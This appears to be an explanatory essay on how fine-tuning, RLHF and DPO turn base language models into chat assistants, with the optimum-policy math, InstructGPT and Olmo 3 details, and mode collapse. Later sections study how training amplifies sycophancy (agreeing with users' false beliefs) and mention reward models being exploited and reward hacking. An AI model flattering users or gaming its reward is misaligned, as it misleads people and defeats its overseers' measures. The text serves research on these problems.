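# How fine-tuning and human feedback turn language models into chat assistants, and change which context they rely on

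## From text predictor to chat assistant

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It can write at any length by picking a piece, appending it and repeating the computation. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. In post-training, they train the base model further on example conversations and on judgements of its replies, producing a chat model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Post-training produces most of what users recognise as an assistant, including replying in turns and in a fairly uniform style. It also changes which parts of the input the model relies on, and it can weaken abilities that the base model had.

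*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while the fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. On the web, such questions often appear in quizzes or worksheets, where another question follows. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what follows, so a base model might continue with more questions even if it has learned the answer.

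*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern in actual outputs from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When given an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options but no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 answered the code question roughly half the time.

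A user can get answers from a base model by writing text whose most likely continuation is an answer. Putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it is often enough, and adding a few solved examples first (a few-shot prompt) works better. One effect of post-training is to make this preparation unnecessary. How much more it does is harder to establish and depends on the details of the training.

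### Tokens, prediction and attention

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. Barolo's guide for researchers, *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), describes how an algorithm builds a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens from the chunks of text that occur most often. Most tokens are whole words, and the rest are fragments or single characters. A model may therefore receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens instead of ten letters, which is why older models miscounted its r's.

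Pretraining adjusts the parameters, written θ, so as to lower a single number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula contains no term for truth or usefulness. If a passage could continue in many ways, the model minimizes the loss by giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs in the data.

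To write text, software usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different continuations. Setting a parameter called temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be picked.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. Barolo's example is the word "bank". It starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, and ends up with a very different representation in each. The step that brings in the surrounding words is attention. For the token at position i, the model computes a weight for every position j up to and including i:

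$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The vectors q (the query) and k (the key) come from the current representations of the two tokens, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights add up to one. The model mixes information from all these positions in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the representation of token i. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own parameters.

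A model can thus draw an answer from two sources. One is the context, all the text before the token it is about to write, which influences that token through attention. The other is parametric memory, the information its parameters retain from training. The two normally agree on the capital of France. If the prompt contains a document that names Lyon as the capital, they conflict, and the model's answer depends on how training has balanced them. Post-training changes the parameters, including those that produce the attention weights, so it can shift this balance even if no one intended it to.

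### The chat template and supervised fine-tuning

A chat model still predicts the next token, and it receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens. The chat template is the rule for building that sequence. According to the RLHF Book, a base model has only a few special tokens, such as those marking the beginning and end of a text. A chat template adds markers that show which role each message belongs to. The three traditional roles are the system (instructions from whoever deploys the model, placed once at the start), the user and the assistant.

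An example conversation in the RLHF Book has a system message that tells the model to talk like a pirate and a user who asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The template places the system message first and the question second, each between a marker that opens that speaker's turn and a closing marker. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is a reply, which the model writes one token at a time until it produces a closing marker. The software then stops the model and shows the user the reply, which in this example is "Oh just 6." If the user then asks whether the model is sure, the software appends that question in its own markers, opens a new assistant turn and feeds the whole sequence through the model again, because the model has no other record of the conversation.

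Templates differ between model families, and newer ones include more roles, such as one for the output of a search tool. Before templates became standard, people labeled the speakers by hand. Some of the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted to GPT-3 were plain-text dialogues with lines that began with "Human:" or "AI:".

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, teaches the model to fill the assistant's turn. Developers collect conversations with good replies, put them into the template and continue training with the same loss as in pretraining, except for a mask:

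$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the assistant is supposed to write and 0 for all others. In the pirate conversation, it is 0 for the system's instruction, the helicopter question, and the markers around them. It is also 0 for the marker that opens the assistant's turn, since the software supplies it. The mask is 1 for "Oh just 6." and normally for the closing marker after it, so the model learns to stop. In a conversation with several replies, developers commonly either count every assistant turn in the loss or count only the last one and treat the earlier replies as context. Under the second choice, "Oh just 6." would drop out of the loss once the user has asked the follow-up question, and only the second reply would count.

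The model still reads masked tokens, and training adjusts how their content affects the reply, but the model is no longer trained to predict them. SFT improves the prediction of replies to instructions and questions, and no part of the loss preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

Developers limit the damage by changing the model in smaller steps. The RLHF Book puts the usual step size for SFT at a tenth to a hundredth of that for pretraining. In the book's suggested exercise, a base model with about one billion parameters starts out rambling, repeating the prompt and producing malformed role markers. After only a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should.

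### From comparisons to reinforcement learning

SFT needs someone to write a good reply to every prompt. Judging replies is easier than writing them, and people can also judge qualities that are hard to demonstrate. The next steps of the classic pipeline therefore use comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to a prompt, and people rank them.

A reward model turns the rankings into numbers. It is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced, so that it outputs one score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y and no longer outputs probabilities for the next token. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

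$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people actually made by lowering the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all pairs of a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

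The third step is reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Together with the reward model, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity that it maximises is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

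The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and E is an average over prompts x from a collection D and replies y that the model itself writes. In SFT, the replies come from elsewhere. The first term in the brackets is the score, and the second is the KL penalty. The penalty uses the ratio between the probability that the model now gives to its reply and the probability under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which this stage started. Averaged over replies, the logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero if nothing has changed. A larger β strengthens the penalty and keeps the model closer to the reference.

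The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate, learned from a limited set of replies. A model trained to raise its score will drift towards replies that score well for the wrong reasons. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, which still lets the model change a lot. One extra point of reward offsets the penalty for a log ratio of 50. A 100-token reply reaches that ratio when the model makes each token, on average, about 1.65 times as probable as before, which makes the whole reply about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable.

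Two later methods have partly replaced this procedure. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the same kind of pairs but doesn't need a separate reward model or new replies generated during training. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring each against the reference model, and β has the same role as before. The method follows from the exact solution of the objective above.

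The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the result. The program compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution, runs tests on computer code, or checks whether a reply has the requested number of paragraphs. The score doesn't use human preferences, so there is no reward model to exploit, but the checks can still be too narrow.

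### InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a model family that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, established the three-step pipeline. Researchers had already developed learning from human comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and had since used it to train models that summarise text. Others had tried human feedback as a reward in dialogue systems. OpenAI applied the method to a wider range of tasks, since the prompts came mostly from customers with many different purposes. Writing tasks made up 46% of the prompts, open questions 12% and chat 8%. About 96% were in English.

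The pipeline had one dataset for each step. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts with replies written by labellers. The labellers also wrote most of the prompts, because early customers seldom wrote their GPT-3 prompts as instructions. The comparison set held 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine replies. Each ranking contains many pairs (36 for nine replies), so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The reinforcement-learning set held 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the replies.

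OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labelling, and chose them with a screening test. Nineteen of them answered a survey about themselves. About three quarters of these were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Any two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one labeller saw each comparison. The reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The contractors followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned this group's preferences rather than human preferences in general.

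When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that it hedged because they had instructed labellers to reward modesty about what one knows. In their explanation, labellers favoured hedged replies, the reward model learned this preference, and reinforcement learning amplified it.

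In the main result, labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's reply 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt in front of the request. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one. A good prompt therefore achieved part of the improvement that post-training did. The model trained with SFT alone ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the model trained with the full pipeline.

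Most of the test prompts came from people who were using early InstructGPT models, and such prompts suit a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results barely changed. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences as the first. The finding about which replies people prefer is solid, but it does not show that the small model had more knowledge or better judgement. On TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

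The improvement took relatively little computation. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI mixed some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to limit the drop in performance on standard language tasks.

### A recent open recipe: Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest descriptions of a current pipeline. The Allen Institute for AI, the Seattle research institute that developed the models, released the data and intermediate versions (checkpoints) from every stage along with the finished models. The team trained several lines of models from one base model. Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

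The Instruct line starts from the Think line after its SFT stage, rather than from the base model, because this raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter version from 44.5 to 47.8, and the finished model showed no remnants of the reasoning text. It then goes through a second round of SFT on 2,152,112 prompts, well over a hundred times as many as InstructGPT had. They include about 302,000 from real conversations with chatbots, 228,000 examples of using tools such as web search, and large sets of mathematics, code and logic problems. Much of the reply text comes from other language models. The team replaced replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in older data with replies by GPT-4.1.

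The preference stage uses DPO on 259,922 pairs of replies, with almost no human labelling. *Olmo 3* describes two main sources of pairs, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 from each. For the first, a large model (Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters) writes the preferred reply and a tiny one from the same family (0.6 billion) writes the rejected reply. Nobody compares the two, since the large model's reply is assumed to be better. For the second, a GPT model judges replies from several models. The remaining 10,000 or so pairs come from synthetic multi-turn conversations.

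When Ettinger and colleagues used only strong models to write the candidate replies, training on the judged pairs brought no gain over their older preference data, probably because the preferred and rejected replies were too similar. The pairs became useful after the team had weak models write some of the candidates and always used the worst reply as the rejected one.

The preferred reply in a pair also tended to be the longer one, because large models write more than small ones and the GPT judge tended to prefer longer replies. A model trained on such pairs learns to be wordy. The team therefore kept only those chat pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks at that stage, but the team's testers almost always preferred the shorter replies.

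The final stage is reinforcement learning on chat, mathematics and code. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes this stage as using verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. In open-ended chat, where no program can check the replies, a language model judges them. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage show how differently the stages work.

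| Benchmark | What it measures | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat replies, rated by a language model | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |

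DPO produced the large gain in rated chat quality. Reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of that gain but more than doubled the score on the harder mathematics. The knowledge score barely changed. "Post-training" therefore covers several interventions that can have opposite effects, and comparing only the base model with the finished chat model does not show which of them caused a difference.

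The recipe also differs from textbook RLHF in that no person ranked the pairs and the last stage has no explicit term, such as a KL penalty, to keep the model near its starting point. Findings about models trained on human comparisons with such a penalty may or may not apply here.

### The large laboratories, and the missing base models

The large commercial laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the aim of post-training in one sentence, as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also reports there that it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", so human comparisons are still part of commercial practice, though the card gives no figure for their share. The card also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which exists during training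 and is used for tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) attributes improvements in alignment to changes at stages from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If so, some of the assistant's behaviour now originates before post-training begins.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek discloses more about its training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialist models for different domains, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then replaced the earlier joint round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own replies and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. The technical report on its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, with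 no new algorithm. It attributes essentially all of the gains to larger and more varied collections of automatically checkable tasks. The order of the stages has therefore changed little since InstructGPT, but the source of the training signal is now very different from the 40 contractors used then.

Researchers' access to a model limits what they can learn about the effects of this training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models available only through an application or a programming interface from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most open-weight models come without their training data and code, and Olmo is one of the few exceptions.

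Researchers can compare a chat model with its base model only if the developer has released both, and the leading commercial laboratories generally do not release their base models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, notes that every model available only through an interface has already gone through post-training. Such a model can be compared only with other companies' chat models, which differ in everything else as well. The study therefore uses three series of open-weight checkpoints, each with a base model and three later stages. The three series are not fully independent, because two of them start from versions of Llama 3.1 and share one post-training recipe.

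Nearly all direct evidence on what post-training changes comes from open-weight families like these, and mostly from models much smaller than the ones people use every day. Even with open weights, researchers can't always compare a chat model with its base, since Alibaba published the chat version of the popular Qwen 3 32B without the base model. Applying the results to Claude or GPT-6 requires assuming that the large laboratories' training works in broadly similar ways. What they have published makes this plausible, but outsiders cannot test it.

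Base models have also changed. GPT-3 was trained on a broad mass of internet text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in roughly the last 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's main training, before the stage that extends its context, to prepare the model for post-training. They left out most of the special formatting, and when they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, a plain prompt worked far better than a standard chat template. Still, a recent base model has already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, so comparing a chat model with it probably understates how far the chat model has moved from simply predicting human writing.

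## What the training objective predicts

For any reward and any β, a short calculation gives the exact distribution of replies that best balances reward against the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. It shows what the trained model keeps from the reference model, which replies become more likely, and how much a small preference among raters affects the result. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training does not.

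### The best balance of reward and penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive this optimum in a few lines. Fix a prompt x and suppose that training can set the probability of every possible reply freely. The objective for that prompt is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

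The second form only moves the reward inside the logarithm. Its denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing by its sum, Z(x), fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting π* into the objective leaves

$$J = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

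Only the last term depends on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

In words, the optimum multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two replies a and b, the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

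The change in two replies' relative frequency depends only on their reward gap divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Replies with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. A reply that the reference model could never produce stays impossible.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) takes the place of the evidence. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argues for this reading because maximising reward alone makes the distribution collapse.

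The meaning of β varies between papers, and a reader who misses this will get the results backwards. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) use β for the reciprocal of the β in Rafailov and colleagues' notation, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. A β of 10 in these two papers is a β of 0.1 in that notation.

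### DPO from the same formula

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, far too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so at the optimum, reward minus β times the log ratio should be equal for all replies to that prompt. Checking this equality tests whether training has reached the optimum, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) turns the test into a training method.

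The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z(x) drops out. DPO puts the model in training in place of π* and adjusts it until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. If $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to a reply, divided by the reply's probability under the reference model, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l) \big) \big]$$

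When training begins, the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is 50% for every pair. Most of the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1. With that value, the two logarithms must differ by 10 to raise the predicted chance to 73%, which means the preferred reply must become about 22,000 times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start.

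Each DPO training step puts more weight on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The DPO paper reports that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so what follows from the formula applies to both.

### A rare form and a slight taste

Suppose a reference model answers a question directly in 5% of its replies and otherwise continues with more questions or other text. A direct answer gets a reward of 2, and everything else gets 0. The odds of a direct answer start at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. At β = 1, the formula multiplies them by exp(2), or 7.4, and the share of direct answers rises to 28%. At β = 0.5, the factor is exp(4), or 55, and the share is 74%. At β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and the share is 99.9%.

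Training has made a rare form of reply the usual one, although the reference model could already produce it. This does not make the answers more accurate. If raters reward only directness, right and wrong direct answers become more likely by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong among them does not change.

The same arithmetic applies to matters of taste, such as whether to write the same content as a bulleted list or a paragraph. Suppose the reference model produces each version half of the time, and the list earns 0.2 more reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means raters choose the list in 55% of comparisons, a very weak preference. The optimal model writes the list 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1, and 98% at β = 0.05.

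Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the general rule. If a share α of raters prefers one reply, perfect training multiplies its odds by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, a model that initially gave both kinds of reply equally often reproduces the split among raters, and any smaller β exaggerates it. With the 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, if 55% of judgements favour a list, the optimal model gives a list in 99.995% of replies. A slight preference among raters can therefore become nearly uniform behaviour in the model, even if neither the raters nor the reward model makes an error. Dierking and colleagues make the same point about opinions, where a slight majority in the annotation data can become a strong preference for the majority's view.

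### Why the target is narrow

Several experiments have found that reinforcement learning makes a model's replies less varied. Researchers often blame the training algorithm, for instance because it explores too little. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, examines the training objective instead. It finds that under common settings, even a perfectly trained model would not be diverse, in the sense of giving all high-reward replies a high probability.

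A weak penalty and unequal rewards are enough to make the target distribution narrow. If the reference model gives two replies the same probability but their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. A model that matched this target would almost never produce the second reply, even if a person would call both excellent.

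On mathematics tasks, a program typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. A correct solution that was 15 times less likely than another stays 15 times less likely, whatever the value of β.

When replies differ in both reward and reference probability, which one training favors depends on β. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one kind of reply had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while a second kind had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The formula gives them equal probability at a β of about 0.13. In the simulation, training favored the first kind when β was 0.15 and the second when it was 0.10. Both remain common only when β is near 0.13.

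The target is therefore diverse only if the penalty is strong relative to the reward differences among good replies and the reference model already spreads its probability over those replies. A strong penalty also preserves more of the bad replies. Replacing the usual KL penalty with its reverse, which measures the divergence from the reference model to the trained one, does not remove the difficulty. Some researchers had favoured that version because they thought it covered more of the alternatives.

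*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every reply with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This only appears to contradict the results above, since a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still nonzero. GX-Chen and colleagues use "collapse" in a different sense, and theirs is the only kind that a user would notice by asking the same question ten times.

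Their theory only partly explains their experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write either a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs ended with the model writing a single number, in most cases the 1, which had been more likely from the start. For equal rewards, the formula predicts that the ratio between the two answers stays the same, so it can't explain why one answer disappeared or why any run ended with the 2. The training process must have contributed to the collapse.

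*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation. When training raises the average reward in small steps, it pushes each outcome in proportion to that outcome's current probability. If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the more likely one gets the larger push, which increases its lead and makes its next push larger still. A KL penalty weakens this effect but does not remove it.

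In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of the probability on one region. The model covered all four after the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that without a KL penalty, a model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. This finding is relevant to recipes such as Olmo 3's, which omits the penalty during reinforcement learning.

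The network's limits can add to the effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, any gain in the share of correct answers outweighs staying close to the original model, so training shifts the model from a broad set of answers with occasional mistakes to a narrow set that is reliably correct.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward. Among all replies above a quality threshold, they pick the one that the reference model finds likeliest, z, and give every other good reply y the reward

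$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The added term cancels the reference model's preference for z, so all good replies become equally probable at the optimum. With this reward, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

The evidence is weaker on open-ended chat prompts. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of reply before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after training with two standard algorithms, a drop smaller than the margin of error. With the corrected reward, the average was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. But a measure of how much replies differed in meaning fell by 12 to 15% under every method, including the corrected reward. The theory describes the endpoint of training, which short runs on realistic tasks may not reach.

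### From biased comparisons to sycophancy

A preference for agreement can do more harm than a preference for bulleted lists, because it can make a model confirm mistakes. To trace how this happens, Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

In this analysis, only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply can reveal a difference in average reward between the two kinds of reply. For each such pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, log(P/(1−P)) is the agreeing reply's reward minus the correcting reply's. The average of this gap over all such pairs measures the raters' bias toward agreement. If it is positive, a reward model with unlimited data will score agreeing replies higher on average.

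The learned reward can favour correction on average even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons, because it depends on how strongly raters prefer one reply to another as well as how often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each win 60% of their comparisons against a correcting reply, and the tenth is so obviously bad that it wins only 1%. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which gives an average of about −0.1, in favour of correction.

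The optimum then turns the reward gap into behaviour. Write A = 1 for a reply that agrees and A = 0 for one that corrects. With β as the strength of the penalty, the change in the share of agreeing replies is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the replies the reference model would write, the agreeing ones tend to have larger multipliers exp(r/β). In the second form, p is the share of agreeing replies before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers of agreeing and correcting replies. Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Under a strong penalty, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards, so whether agreement rises or falls depends on the raters' bias.

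When the penalty is weak, a few replies with unusually high rewards can determine whether training increases agreement. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections get 0 and the remaining 1%, the brilliant ones, get 3. Training increases agreement at β = 0.5 but reduces it at β = 0.4, because the brilliant corrections have a much larger multiplier there.

Shapira and colleagues also infer from the factor p(1−p) that a model that is sure of its facts is practically immune, because it almost never agrees with the error. This holds only while the penalty is fairly strong. If agreement starts at 1% and earns 0.5 more reward than correction, the formula has it rising to 1.6% at β = 1 but to 60% at β = 0.1.

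The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from existing sycophancy tests. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the replies written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

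The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The figure for the minority is also uncertain, because the two instructions produced replies that may have differed in tone and length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for this. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing would not be a mistake.

Next they tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They drew N replies to each prompt from a model trained only with SFT and kept the reply with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This confirms the direction, but the test is mild because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' errors more often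 than the SFT version did. This comparison is closer to actual post-training, but it covers only one pair of models.

The proposed remedy is a penalty on agreement. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the RLHF optimum among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model. They prove that exactly one such model exists, and that ordinary training reaches it if developers subtract

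$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

from the reward of every agreeing reply to a prompt with a false belief. If all agreeing replies earn 0.5 more than all corrections, λ is 0.5 and cancels the advantage. Since computing λ for each prompt would be expensive, they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts.

The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove any already present in the reference model. It also requires a program that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, and training against such a detector could teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers did not train a model with the correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

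### What the formula leaves open

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that for real language models, algorithms such as PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT, only approximate π*. Chen and colleagues tested four chat models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat, on pairs of replies that people had compared. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred reply than to the rejected one in 40 to 42% of pairs. Perfect training would have achieved 93 to 99% at typical values of β.

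Part of the gap comes from length, since long replies are less probable and people often prefer them. After a correction for length, the models reached 53 or 54%, against an ideal of 73 to 98%. The comparisons also came from a public dataset that may not resemble the models' training data. Still, the gap is large, and Chen and colleagues found that one reason is that DPO rarely reverses the order of two replies when the reference model ranks them wrongly. A habit that would be nearly uniform at the optimum may therefore be only a strong tendency in the finished model.

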